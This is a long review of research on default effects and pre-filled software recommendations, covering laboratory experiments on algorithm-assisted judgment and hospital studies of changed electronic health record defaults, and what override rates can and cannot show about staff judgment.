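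The telephone calls suggest that asking staff afterwards whether they agreed with the recommendations they accepted may not be a reliable way to check an override rate. Staff may sincerely say yes even if the default influenced them. Warning them beforehand may not help much either. Hollingworth and Barker describe a later experiment with hypothetical directives in which participants learned about the default before they chose, and it still affected their answers. A notice that a field has been pre-filled may therefore do little to make an acceptance more independent.

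*Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports how Chinese patients with advanced cancer responded to similar forms. When comfort was the default, 32.6% chose it and two thirds rejected it, whereas fewer than a quarter of the patients in Philadelphia did. Yet patients chose comfort twice as often when it was the default as they did on a comparable form with no default. A default that most people don't want can therefore have a substantial effect even though people often override it.

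### Defaults that people reject

Some defaults fail because they are too demanding. Hollingworth and Barker cite a study of British workplace pensions in which the default contribution was 12% of pay, higher than in most schemes. Only 25% of employees kept it, an override rate of 75%, even though people are usually slow to change their pension arrangements. Most of those who overrode it, 60% of all employees, moved to a lower rate. The same article describes an experiment with thermostats at the OECD's headquarters. Lowering the default temperature by one degree in winter reduced the average setting more than lowering it by two degrees did, because the larger drop left many people cold enough to turn the heating up.

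These cases give an organisation some reason to trust a low override rate when users care about the outcome and can easily change the default. Staff who kept a plainly bad recommendation under those conditions would be acting differently from the employees who changed their pension rate. But those employees changed it because the money came out of their own pay, and the people in the OECD offices were cold themselves. A caseworker doesn't feel the consequences of a wrong decision about a claimant in this way.

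Defaults can also provoke resistance. When the Dutch parliament was considering a bill to make everyone an organ donor unless they opted out, registered refusals in one month rose to 40 times their usual number, and some came from people who had previously agreed to donate. Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024), in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, discuss the two comparisons in Jachimowicz and colleagues' collection in which the default made people less likely to accept an option. Patients were less likely to attend a repeat colonoscopy when the clinic had booked it for them. Parents were less willing to have their sons vaccinated against a sexually transmitted virus at school when consent was the default, perhaps because refusing let them object to the school's involvement. Both defaults protected people against an unlikely harm but were certain to inconvenience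 them.

Roth and colleagues tested whether experience could lead people to reject such defaults. In their second experiment, 165 people chose between two options 100 times, with the recommended one already selected. After each choice they saw what both options would have paid. One group's default was always slightly better. The other group's alternative paid one point more than the default in 90% of rounds and ten points less in the remaining 10%, so the default was better by 0.1 points on average. The continue button stayed inactive for two seconds, so people had less to gain from clicking straight through.

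About 90% of participants accepted the default at the start. Those for whom it was always better accepted it in 89% of rounds overall. In the other group, acceptance fell to 38% by the third round and averaged 33%, even though the default was still the better choice. Roth and colleagues suggest that people judge from a handful of past experiences. The chance that five remembered rounds include none of the rare losses from rejecting the default is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and someone who remembers only such rounds will think rejecting it is the better choice.

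### What carries over to professional decisions

Unlike most people in these experiments, a professional has made the same kind of decision before. A patient completing her first advance directive may have no settled view, and the form helps create one. An experienced caseworker may know what she thinks of a claim as soon as she has read it, which should make the default less persuasive but doesn't make a rejection any quicker to write.

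Small delays also add up when people make the same kind of decision repeatedly. The patients in Philadelphia crossed out an option only once. If rejecting a recommendation takes five minutes longer than accepting it, a caseworker who disagrees with 40 of her 1,000 monthly cases needs an extra three hours and twenty minutes a month to reject them all. If her manager counts closed cases, she has to make up that time elsewhere. The consent-banner result probably applies in part. A caseworker will soon learn where a hidden "Reject" button is, so she won't accept recommendations because she can't find it, as some web visitors may, but the additional clicks will take time whenever she rejects one.

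Jachimowicz and colleagues found no detectable difference in default effects between choices that mainly benefited the person choosing and those that mainly benefited others. This is some reason to expect default effects when people decide for someone else. But people who give to charity or become organ donors are deciding about their own money or body, whereas a caseworker decides about a stranger's income, following rules and working under a supervisor.

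The greatest difference may be in whether people see the results of their choices. Participants in Roth and colleagues' experiment saw the result of both options within seconds, and their behaviour changed within three rounds. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation to refuse a claim may never find out whether the claimant was entitled to the money, unless the claimant appeals. She can work with a bad default for years without seeing the results that would teach her to reject it.

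## Laboratory experiments with pre-filled recommendations

In a laboratory, researchers can give two groups the same cases and recommendations and change only whether the software's answer is already selected. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran an early test of this kind with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the test, 1,156 people estimated the risk that a criminal defendant, if released, would be rearrested before trial or miss a court date, and 732 people estimated the risk that a borrower would fail to repay a loan.

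Each participant read 40 short profiles of real cases and estimated the risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Green and Chen knew how each case had turned out and paid up to $2 extra for accuracy. They randomly assigned participants to six conditions. The control group had no software. The plain display showed an algorithm's estimate as a number with the profile. The pre-selected condition showed the same number with the matching answer already filled in. In the judge-first condition, participants gave their own estimate, then saw the algorithm's and answered again. Of the other two conditions, one added an explanation of the estimate and the other added feedback on the outcome after each case.

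### Influence and overrides

Green and Chen measured how far the algorithm moved people's answers:

I = (p − b) / (r − b)

where p is the participant's estimate, r is the algorithm's, and b is the average estimate of the control group for the same case. Suppose people without software put a defendant's risk at 30% on average and the algorithm puts it at 50%. A participant who sees the algorithm's figure and answers 40% has an influence score of (40 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 0.5. An override log would count her answer as a rejection, although the algorithm moved her halfway.

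The formula compares a participant with other people rather than with herself, so someone who would have said 50% without help still gets an influence score of 1. The judge-first condition avoids this problem because b is then the participant's own first answer.

### An answer already selected

Green and Chen scored each prediction by its squared error, on a scale where 1 was perfect. In the pretrial setting, the average score was 0.750 for the control group, 0.774 for the plain display and 0.803 for the algorithm alone. Scores in the pre-selected condition did not differ significantly from those with the plain display in either setting.

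Green and Chen do not report the share of participants who left the pre-selected answer in place, so acceptance has to be inferred from accuracy. They did find that participants were more accurate in conditions where they matched the algorithm more often. If pre-selection had made many more people accept the algorithm's answer, their scores should have moved towards 0.803. The effect on acceptance was therefore probably modest.

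This result gives little evidence about screens that make rejection laborious. Rejecting the algorithm's pre-selected answer took one click, the same as giving any answer in the plain display, and accepting it took none. Green and Chen note that some real systems treat the risk score as the presumptive answer and require judges to justify any departure, but their participants never had to explain their answers.

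### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Participants who judged first were more accurate than those with the plain display, scoring 0.782 against 0.774 in the pretrial setting and 0.813 against 0.802 for loans. The improvement was small. In the pretrial setting, Green and Chen would have expected about the same gain from keeping the plain display and making the algorithm 0.9% more accurate.

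Much of the benefit came before participants saw the recommendation for the current case. In the pretrial setting, their first answers scored 0.772, compared with 0.750 for the control group. That difference of 0.022 was more than two-thirds of their total advantage. Green and Chen suggest that participants had learned to judge later cases by seeing the algorithm's estimates for earlier ones. Seeing its estimate for the current case added 0.010.

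The algorithm's influence also differed less by race when participants judged first. When the algorithm's risk estimate was higher than people's own, its influence in the plain display was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. In the judge-first condition, the gap was 0.07. Some of this decrease could be due to the different baseline in the influence formula, but the gap also shrank by about three quarters on a second measure, based on how far participants departed from the algorithm.

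Participants who matched the algorithm more often tended to score better, so judging first probably didn't make participants reject it more. An organisation that adopted this design might see no rise in its override rate, but it would have a record of what each caseworker thought before she saw the recommendation. If she first wrote "continue the benefit" and then accepted "send for review", the log would show that the software had changed her decision.

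*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology software, uses this record to count automation bias, defined as cases in which the participant's unaided estimate was right, the software was wrong, and the participant's final answer was wrong. It also measures reliance by dividing the distance a participant moved from her first estimate by the sum of that distance and her remaining distance from the software's answer. For a first estimate of 30%, a recommendation of 50% and a final answer of 40%, the result is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5, the same as Green and Chen's measure. But if she moves away from the recommendation, to 20%, Green and Chen's measure is −0.5 while this ratio is 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25, so she appears to rely a little on the advice she moved away from.

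### Pre-ticked orders and pre-filled labels

When a doctor admits a patient, the hospital's software often shows an order set, a list of tests and treatments she can request together. In *Better Medicine by Default*, Ansher, Ariely and colleagues (2014) gave 45 medical residents order sets for three invented patients. Half of the designs had every order ticked in advance, and half listed the same orders unticked. Residents with pre-ticked lists ordered more items, including more that the patient didn't need (errors of commission), while those with unticked lists left out more items that the patient did need (errors of omission).

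The two lists contained the same options, and changing any option took a click. A tick could still imply endorsement. Merely listing an order may have a similar effect. Leis, Frost and Bryce (2017), in *Standard admission order sets promote ordering of unnecessary investigations*, found in a simulation that an admission form could encourage unnecessary tests by listing them as options.

The effect in Ansher and colleagues' experiment seemed limited to less severe errors. Residents generally corrected a wrong default when leaving it could have seriously harmed the patient. This is the best laboratory evidence that professionals save their effort for the decisions that matter, though 45 people with three cases each had few chances to make a severe mistake. *Better Medicine by Default*, the Center for Advanced Hindsight's summary of the experiment, points out that low-risk mistakes can still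 lead to unnecessary treatment and expense. A low override rate across a whole order set could therefore reflect both careful decisions about dangerous drugs and little thought about routine blood tests.

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied a longer task. Eighteen clinicians, most of them senior medical students, marked the medical terms in patient notes and labeled each with one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. In the later stage, most participants received notes in which software had already marked and labeled some terms. They could accept a suggestion with one click or discard it with another button. To correct a label, they had to open it and choose another.

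The clinicians accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions. When the software had marked a real term but labelled it wrongly, the median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels unchanged. Most accepted between 10% and 20%, but one accepted 8% and another 58%, and neither figure matched how well that clinician had done the task without pre-filled labels. Ten clinicians accepted the label "persistence", a concept defined as mental perseverance, for a persistent cough.

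These differences would be hard to interpret in an ordinary log. In the main version of the experiment, 15% of the labels were wrong. At that error rate, if reviewers change no correct labels, one who accepts 8% of the wrong ones overrides about 14% of all labels, and one who accepts 58% of them overrides about 6%. A manager who didn't know how many labels were wrong might take the lower rate as a sign that the second reviewer's software was working better.

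Effort does not explain every error they left in place. One group of five also saw suggestions in which the software had marked the wrong text, such as the word "sister" or a phrase that ran across two sentences. They kept 33% of these on average, even though discarding one was about as easy as accepting it. They may not have looked closely, or may have thought an extra mark did little harm.

The suggestions also affected how many terms clinicians found among those the software had not marked. Clinicians with suggestions found a median of 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for clinicians without them. The comparison group had only three members, but each person's results can also be compared with their own earlier work. Between the two stages, clinicians who received suggestions found 12% fewer such terms on average, while those who didn't found 4% more. An override rate would not include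 this loss, because the software made no recommendation about these terms.

The clinicians didn't notice the change. All those who received suggestions said these had made it easier to find the remaining terms. Green and Chen's participants also judged themselves poorly. In the loans setting, among participants who saw pre-selected answers, those who felt more confident performed worse.

Automation bias can occur without a default, so pre-filling may not have caused all the wrong labels that Levy and colleagues' clinicians accepted. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested drug warnings in simulated prescribing. Participants wrongly avoided a safe prescription in 7.4% of scenarios without software and in 64.3% when the software gave a false warning. They missed a real prescribing problem in 49.1% of scenarios without software and in 77.8% when the software failed to warn them. To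 isolate the effect of pre-filling, an experiment needs a group that sees the same advice with nothing selected.

### A default that required reasons

Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues included such a group in *Higher Quality and Lower Cost from Improving Hospital Discharge Decision Making*. They asked 20 resident physicians and 105 fourth-year medical students to decide when to discharge surgical patients, using 30 real, anonymous charts. On each "experimental day", a participant considered three patients and either discharged each one or kept them for another day. A successful discharge earned $5. If a patient had to be readmitted, the participant earned nothing for that discharge and had to treat the patient again.

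The baseline group had only the hospital's usual records. The information group also saw a graph of the patient's readmission risk, charts of the most relevant clinical measurements, and a recommendation on whether to discharge the patient. The default group saw the same material but had to tick or type reasons for overruling a recommendation.

| | Baseline | Information | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
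| Participants | 43 | 42 | 40 |
| Average hospital stay before any readmission | 7.77 days | 7.16 days | 6.68 days |
| Patients readmitted | 10.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| Average earnings per experimental day | $2.83 | $3.15 | $3.62 |

Patients in the default group went home about a day earlier than those in the baseline group, with no increase in readmissions. Among high-risk patients, readmissions fell by an estimated 4.5 percentage points. But these comparisons combine the effect of having the software with the effect of changing the default. Comparing the default group with the information group isolates the effect of the default, but the evidence for it is weaker. The difference in daily earnings had a p-value of 0.046, which was not significant after Cox and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

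The experiment's "default" also differed from a pre-filled field. In a hospital, the software would begin the discharge order, but in the experiment both groups had to click one of two buttons. The default group's second button read "Overrule and Enter Reasons" and led to a form. The experiment therefore tested the effect of having to explain a rejection, and of any sense that the recommendation was now official policy, more than the effect of a pre-filled answer.

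The default group's better results don't prove that its members were right to follow the software. Cox and colleagues used the statistical model behind the recommendations to determine how likely each patient was to be readmitted, so participants who trusted the model had a built-in advantage. They acknowledge that the experiment tested whether doctors would use the model's information, and that only a trial on hospital wards could also test whether the model was good.

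The effort of overriding a recommendation can't explain everything the default group did. On some days the evidence was too close for the software to make a recommendation, so it left the decision to the physician. The information and default groups then saw identical screens, with nothing to override and no form to fill in. The default group still discharged patients about half a day sooner than the baseline group on those days, while the information group showed no clear difference. Cox and colleagues think that expecting to give reasons had made people pay more attention to the charts. Participants may also have learned the level of acceptable risk implied by the software's recommendations and applied it when there was no recommendation. In either case, the form affected participants' judgment as well as their willingness to act on it.

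### Sensitivity and the threshold for a decision

Signal detection theory measures sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell cases apart, separately from the decision threshold, which is how much evidence she needs before she says yes. Accuracy combines the two. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used the theory to compare software that gives a recommendation with software that only helps the user explore the evidence. Their 290 British participants looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a particular theme was present.

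If H is the share of themes present that a participant reports, and F is the share of absent themes that she also reports, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where d′ is sensitivity and c is the threshold. Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A higher c means that the person demands more evidence before reporting a theme.

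| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with a low threshold | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Participant with a high threshold | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |

If half of the puzzles contain the theme, both people are right 67% of the time, but one person's mistakes are mostly seeing the theme where it's absent, while the other's are mostly missing it. In a fraud investigation, the first would accuse innocent people and the second would let guilty people go.

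Benk and Miller found no significant differences in accuracy or sensitivity between the designs. Compared with participants who had no software, those given a bare recommendation had thresholds 0.19 lower, and those given a recommendation with an explanation had thresholds 0.34 lower. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation had thresholds close to the control group's but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a bare recommendation.

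The recommendation may not have lowered the amount of evidence participants required to report a theme. Participants without software were reluctant to report one. If the software reported themes more readily, participants who sometimes followed it would appear to require less evidence, even if their own standard hadn't changed. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of a default, because it varied whether participants saw a recommendation, not whether it was already selected.

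Its method does apply to overrides. The override rate depends on H, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides, and F, the share of right ones. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a reviewer with the low threshold in the table overrides about 53% of all recommendations, and one with the high threshold overrides about 19%, although they are equally good at spotting errors. A form that makes overriding harder could move reviewers from the low threshold to the high one, and the organisation's override rate would fall by almost two-thirds without any change in the software or the staff's ability.

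Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied how much work it took to reject an AI's recommendation. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the others also had to type the right one. Both groups saw the same recommendations, and neither had a default because everyone had to choose an answer.

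People who had to type a correction made fewer of them. They accepted more wrong figures but also changed fewer right ones, which is consistent with a higher threshold for overriding. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw results, at 68% compared with 66%, but Beck and colleagues found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Typing may have discouraged some people from correcting errors they had noticed. It may also have led others to look up the right figure in the table and find that the AI had been correct. Designs that force reflection are meant to encourage this kind of checking.

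Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid work as weak, and other influences were larger. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. People who distrusted AI were more accurate than people who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through. An office's override rate might therefore change when it hires different reviewers, even if the screen stays the same.

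Withholding recommendations can also change the mix of errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw all of an AI's predictions with clinicians who saw a message deferring to them in place of inaccurate predictions. Withholding the inaccurate predictions reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed a condition that was present.

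*Think Before You Accept* (2026) also compared interfaces, and included a group of students who could accept all of an AI's writing suggestions at once. Because of a technical fault, students in this group who wanted some but not all of the suggestions could select just one, so the group could serve only as a rough baseline.

### What simulated cases leave out

Most participants in the largest of these experiments were not professionals in the task. Green and Chen caution that their online workers may not behave like judges or loan officers. A judge's knowledge of courts could make her more willing to overrule an algorithm than a stranger reading a five-line profile, but concern for her reputation could make her less willing. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against shifts in threshold, but the experts in their study were members of the public who knew more about word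 puzzles than other participants.

Clinicians are more representative participants, but wrong labels in Levy and colleagues' experiment had no effect on patients, so participants may have been less careful than they would be at work. Evidence on whether stakes change behaviour is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants and found no effect, perhaps because the prize was small and unlikely. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), putting money at stake made people more likely to override an AI's advice and improved their accuracy when they had that advice. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate how often people accept wrong advice when they care about the result.

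Other features of a laboratory could make friction look weaker than it is. Green and Chen's participants made 40 predictions, whereas a caseworker may face 1,000 cases a month with more waiting. Cox and colleagues imitated a crowded hospital by limiting some participants to 45 experimental days. Readmissions rose from 7.8% to 11.9% of discharges, so pressure affected the quality of decisions, but Cox and colleagues don't report whether it changed the effect of the default. None of these experiments had supervisors who might question an override months later.

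Simulations also leave out the other people who influence a decision. A nurse may question a pre-ticked order, a pharmacist may cancel it, or a senior doctor may already have decided what the patient needs. In *Default options in the ICU*, a review of defaults in intensive care, Hart and Halpern (2014) report that defaults often have less influence in practice than their designers predicted.

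## Changed defaults in working health-record systems

Some hospitals have changed a default in their electronic health record and published what happened to prescriptions and tests. These studies are less controlled than laboratory experiments. A hospital usually changes the screen for everyone on the same day, so researchers have to compare doctors with their own past behaviour or with colleagues in another department. But the studies show what doctors do when treating their own patients at their usual pace, alongside colleagues who may question their orders.

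### Three redesigns of one choice

The University of Pennsylvania's health system (Penn) has tried two ways of getting doctors to prescribe generic drugs, which have the same active ingredients as brand-name drugs and usually cost less. In January 2012 it changed what internal medicine doctors saw when they searched for a brand-name drug. The first screen had previously listed the brand-name products followed by their generic equivalents. After the change, it showed only the generics, and doctors had to click on another tab to find the brand.

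*Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014) compared two internal medicine clinics, where the default changed, with two family medicine clinics, where the screen stayed the same. Generic prescribing rose 5.4 percentage points more in the internal medicine clinics (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.7). The difference was 10.5 points for beta-blockers, which treat heart conditions, and 4.0 points for statins, which lower cholesterol. For a class of stomach-acid drugs it was 2.1 points, which could have been due to chance.

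In November 2014 Penn took a different approach in every specialty, adding a box labelled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen, as *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) describes. If the doctor left the box empty, the software prescribed the generic, even if she had picked the brand. The generic share rose from 75% to 98%, according to Social Work Today.

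Malhotra, Cheriff and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of an e-Prescribing interface redesign on rates of generic drug prescribing*, studied a similar design at another academic practice. The software replaced a brand-name drug with its generic equivalent as the doctor entered the order, and the doctor could restore the brand with one click. Among drugs that had a generic equivalent, the share prescribed as generics rose from 39.7% to 95.9%.

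Penn's tab hid the override path, while its checkbox was on the prescription screen, yet the tab had by far the smaller effect. It removed about a quarter of the brand-name prescriptions that the internal medicine doctors had been writing, whereas the checkbox and the one-click override each removed more than nine in ten. The studies covered different drugs, specialties and years, and the tab's 5.4 points exclude any general trend towards generics, while the other two figures include it. Still, the designs probably explain part of the gap. A doctor who searched for a brand and found it missing had to decide whether to look further. With the checkbox, she could pick the brand out of habit and still prescribe the generic. Penn Medicine quotes the study's lead author, Mitesh Patel, as saying that defaults "have to be well-designed" to achieve their goals.

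Keeping the brand took only one click, so most of the doctors who never clicked can't have minded much about losing it. Many had probably never cared who made the drug and had chosen the brand name only to identify it. Doctors often remember a drug by its brand name, and American pharmacists can usually supply the generic anyway unless the prescriber forbids it.

The differences between types of drug fit this explanation. Generics made up only 8.6% of prescriptions for genitourinary products before the redesign that Malhotra and colleagues studied, and more than 90% afterwards. Doctors with a real objection to those generics are unlikely to have accepted them just to save a click. Generics stayed below 90% in four categories: endocrine drugs, neuromuscular drugs, nutritional products and a miscellaneous group. Doctors may have restored the brand more often in these categories because they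 had a reason to.

Before the default changed, the practice wrote 60% of these prescriptions for brands. Afterwards, about 4% ended up as brands, and a manager who saw only the new log could wrongly conclude that doctors had always favoured generics. It would also be wrong to conclude that doctors silently objected to most of the new generics.

The effects also seem to last. Malhotra and colleagues describe the increase as sustained. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 hospital studies, and all three studies of defaults with at least a year of data found lasting effects. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, people abandoned a default within three rounds once they saw what it cost them, but a doctor who prescribes a generic rarely learns anything that would make her go back to the brand.

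### An order switched on and off again

In a before-and-after study, a trend can look like the effect of a default. An unplanned reversal at the Penn State Hershey Medical Center, a hospital with about 550 beds, largely avoids this problem. When doctors ordered a transfusion, the hospital's order set offered a blood test to check the result, either a hematocrit, which measures the share of red cells, or a platelet count. In 2012 the hospital changed both tests from optional to pre-ticked. About three months later it made the platelet count optional again, because clinicians feared that the extra blood draws through central lines would cause infections, especially in cancer patients.

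*Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets* (Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues, 2015) compares the three periods using the hospital's records.

| Default for the platelet count | Platelet transfusions ordered | Share with a platelet count |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | 1,312 | 7.0% |
| Pre-ticked | 1,256 | 59.4% |
| Optional again | 717 | 7.5% |

Ordering of the hematocrit, which stayed pre-ticked, rose from 8.3% to 57.5%. No guideline settled when to order either test, and the hospital did not change its own advice.

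By the calculation used for the benefits office, doctors would have ordered a count with about 7% of platelet transfusions under either default and with 41% under neither. In the other 52%, they followed the default. About 88% of the counts ordered while the box was pre-ticked were therefore default-dependent.

Doctors unticked the platelet count in 41% of the transfusions for which the software had pre-ticked it. They were probably thinking for themselves in those cases, but nearly nine in ten of the orders they left ticked would not have been placed if the box had started unticked. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that doctors also thought about the recommendations they accepted.

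Almost no doctors kept ordering the count after the hospital removed the tick, so they probably hadn't taken the pre-ticked box as lasting advice that the count was worth having, although they may have taken the removal as advice too. When the box was pre-ticked, doctors unticked it in two cases out of five, so Olson and colleagues go too far in inferring that doctors follow order sets with little thought about what the particular patient needs. No guideline recommended for or against the count, and doctors who thought both options reasonable would have produced the same figures.

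The hospital reversed the default because clinicians complained. The ordering records contained nothing about central lines or infections, and a manager who took the 59% acceptance rate as approval would have left the box ticked.

Olson and colleagues counted a test only if the doctor ordered it within five minutes of the transfusion. A doctor who knew the patient would have blood taken the next morning could leave the box empty and still get a platelet count. The figures for the optional periods therefore understate how many patients had the test, and the default may have changed patients' care less than the orders.

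Other hospital data suggest that a default matters most where practice is unsettled. Raban and colleagues summarise a study of an order set for asthma admissions in which the hospital pre-selected three items. Orders to weigh the patient rose from 79.2% to 94.8%, permission to visit the activity centre from 84.1% to 95.3%, and measurements of peak flow, the speed at which a patient can breathe out, from 18.8% to 55.9%. The default-dependent shares are 16%, 12% and 66%. All three items were on the same form, so the effort needed to change them is unlikely to explain the gap. An organisation that tests a default on one field of a form therefore cannot assume the same result for other fields.

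### A pre-ticked test against an alert

Pennsylvania requires hospitals to offer certain patients a test for hepatitis C, a liver infection that drugs can now cure in more than 95% of cases. Penn first used an interruptive alert that prompted doctors to order the test or give a reason for declining. *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert* (Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues, 2022) compared this alert with a pre-ticked order in the set that doctors use for every admission. Doctors who unticked the order also had to give a reason, such as the patient's refusal. Both original designs therefore required an explanation for declining the test, and the main difference was what happened if the doctor did nothing.

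The trial covered 7,634 patients at two hospitals. It had a stepped-wedge design, meaning that both hospitals began with the old system and switched to the new one at different times, in random order. The table gives the share of eligible patients for whom doctors ordered the test.

| | June to September 2020 | September 2020 to January 2021 | January to April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 41.5% (alert) | 47.5% (alert) | 84.5% (pre-ticked) |
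| Hospital B | 34.5% (alert) | 76.9% (pre-ticked) | 78.5% (pre-ticked) |

Overall, doctors ordered the test for 42.4% of patients with the alert and 80.5% with the pre-ticked order, which makes about 47% of the pre-ticked orders default-dependent. Comparing hospital B before and after its switch instead gives 55%, and comparing the two hospitals in the middle period gives 38%. Hospital A's rate rose by six percentage points in that period although its default had not changed, perhaps because Penn had reworded the alert to cite state law and set up a team to follow up positive results. Subtracting those six points from hospital B's rise also gives 47%.

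The alert was close to an active choice, since it asked the doctor to decide. The comparison therefore suggests that nearly half of the pre-ticked orders were for patients whose doctors would not have ordered the test if asked directly. This 47% includes postponed tests as well as tests that doctors didn't want, because the alert also let doctors defer the decision until they had spoken to the patient, and some who did so presumably forgot to come back to it.

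Patients may not get a test even when the doctor leaves the order in place. On the pre-ticked system, doctors overrode the order for at most 19.5% of eligible patients, but 30.1% never completed the test. Mehta and colleagues suggest that some patients declined and others went home before anyone could draw blood.

### Default opioid quantities

A default quantity can lead doctors to prescribe more tablets than they otherwise would, as well as fewer. Raban and colleagues summarise a 2018 study by Delgado and others of opioid discharge prescriptions before and after a default quantity was introduced. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, and the share for 20 tablets fell from 22.8% to 16.1%. The average number of tablets did not change detectably. Social Work Today reports that doctors also wrote slightly fewer prescriptions for under 10 tablets, so some patients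 probably received more opioids because of a default meant to reduce them, though a log would record their prescriptions as acceptances.

In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) counted the keystrokes and clicks a default saved. When a doctor started a new prescription for a short-acting opioid, the software filled in 12 tablets, a three-day supply, in line with national guidance. Accepting the default took 9 keystrokes and clicks, compared with 24 for writing a longer prescription. The doctor could type over the default without explaining why.

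The study covered 821 prescribers at two New York organisations. At an academic practice, where the form had previously suggested 7 days, 30 days or nothing, the share of prescriptions for three days or less rose from 12% to 31%. The share had already been rising, and after adjusting for that trend, the estimated effect of the default was 11 of the 19 percentage points. At a network of clinics for low-income patients, where the form had been blank, about 44% of prescriptions were already that short. The estimated effect there was 7 points, which could have been due to chance.

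The two sites may not have responded differently, since the academic practice's 11 points falls well within the interval around the clinics' estimate, from −2 to 17 points. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the clinics had less room to improve, but 44% still leaves plenty of room.

Even with the default, about 69% of the academic practice's prescriptions were for more than three days, and each of these took 15 more keystrokes than a short one. The doctors who wrote them evidently had a quantity in mind and were willing to type it. The extra typing may discourage a doctor with a mild preference, but it is a small obstacle to one who thinks her patient will be in pain for a week. At the clinics, the default saved work for prescribers who wanted a short prescription anyway, without clearly changing any decisions. They used 3,552 keystrokes to write 148 short prescriptions in the six months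 before the change, and 1,323 to write 147 afterwards.

In October 2020, a team at the University of Michigan cut the default opioid prescription for young people having their tonsils out from 30 doses to 12, which would meet most patients' needs. The team did not announce the change. Compared with a control group, the share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by 45.3 percentage points, and the number of doses prescribed fell by 29.2%. Patients did not report worse pain control or seek more care for pain.

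Chua, Thorne and colleagues then interviewed 16 surgeons who had worked with the new default (*Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, 2023). Ten of them had written at least one prescription for 12 doses. None had noticed the change, and several of the ten believed it had not affected them. One senior surgeon accepted that it had changed their prescribing, but "not with my knowledge".

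The surgeons' comments suggested that people accept defaults both because they trust the software and because overriding it takes effort. One trainee said, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic", the company that makes the software. Another said that people moving quickly between operations would not override defaults. A senior surgeon thought defaults guided busy trainees more than they guided him or her.

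These interviews are weaker evidence of inattention than they first appear. Eleven of the 16 interviewees were trainees on three-month rotations, so some may never have used the old default and had no change to notice. The interviews also took place up to a year after the prescriptions. And a surgeon could have read "12", thought it about right and signed, without remembering that the default used to be 30. The interviews do add to the doubts about relying on staff to report whether a default influenced them.

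### How often doctors cancel a default order

The largest trial of a default order concerned palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and help seriously ill patients decide what treatment they want. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports this stepped-wedge trial at 11 American hospitals. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Under usual care, a doctor had to request a visit from the palliative care team. Under the new system, the software requested the visit unless the doctor cancelled it.

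Among 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, 16.6% saw the palliative care team under usual care and 43.9% did under the default. Doctors cancelled 9.6% of the default orders, according to the National Institute on Aging's *Can palliative care consults in hospitals improve end of life care* (2024). Their reasons included a lack of current need and that their own team was already addressing the patient's needs. The institute, which funded the trial, concluded from the low cancellation rate that clinicians probably found the process acceptable. Courtright drew much the same conclusion in a Penn Medicine announcement.

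The hospitals made the default order easy to cancel. Courtright and her colleague Scott Halpern, who also led the advance-directive experiment in Philadelphia, explained the design on GeriPal, a podcast that Alex Smith co-hosts. At 2 pm on a patient's second day in hospital, the software created the order but left it inactive for 24 hours, while an alert showed the doctor why the patient qualified and where to cancel. Halpern said that cancelling was no harder than ordering a consultation had been under usual care.

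Even so, most of the orders that doctors left in place seem to have been default-dependent. Doctors let 90.4% of the default orders stand, but only 16.6% of patients had a consultation when doctors had to request it themselves. If 16.6% is also the share of patients who would have had an order without the default, the default-dependent share is 82%. That estimate is probably too high, because some requests under usual care will have gone unfulfilled. If they went unfulfilled as often as the uncancelled default orders did, the share falls to 62%.

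A 9.6% cancellation rate therefore fits with doctors having no objection to the consultations, but it can't show that they thought their patients needed them. Doctors might also let an order stand because it saved them work. The PAIR Center's *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services (REDAPS)* reports interviews with 28 hospital physicians about patients with dementia, the group for whom doctors cancelled least often. The physicians were more willing to accept a consultation because they lacked time and, for some, confidence in their own palliative care skills. They also favoured consultations for reasons of need, when the disease was very advanced or the family was in conflict with the clinical team.

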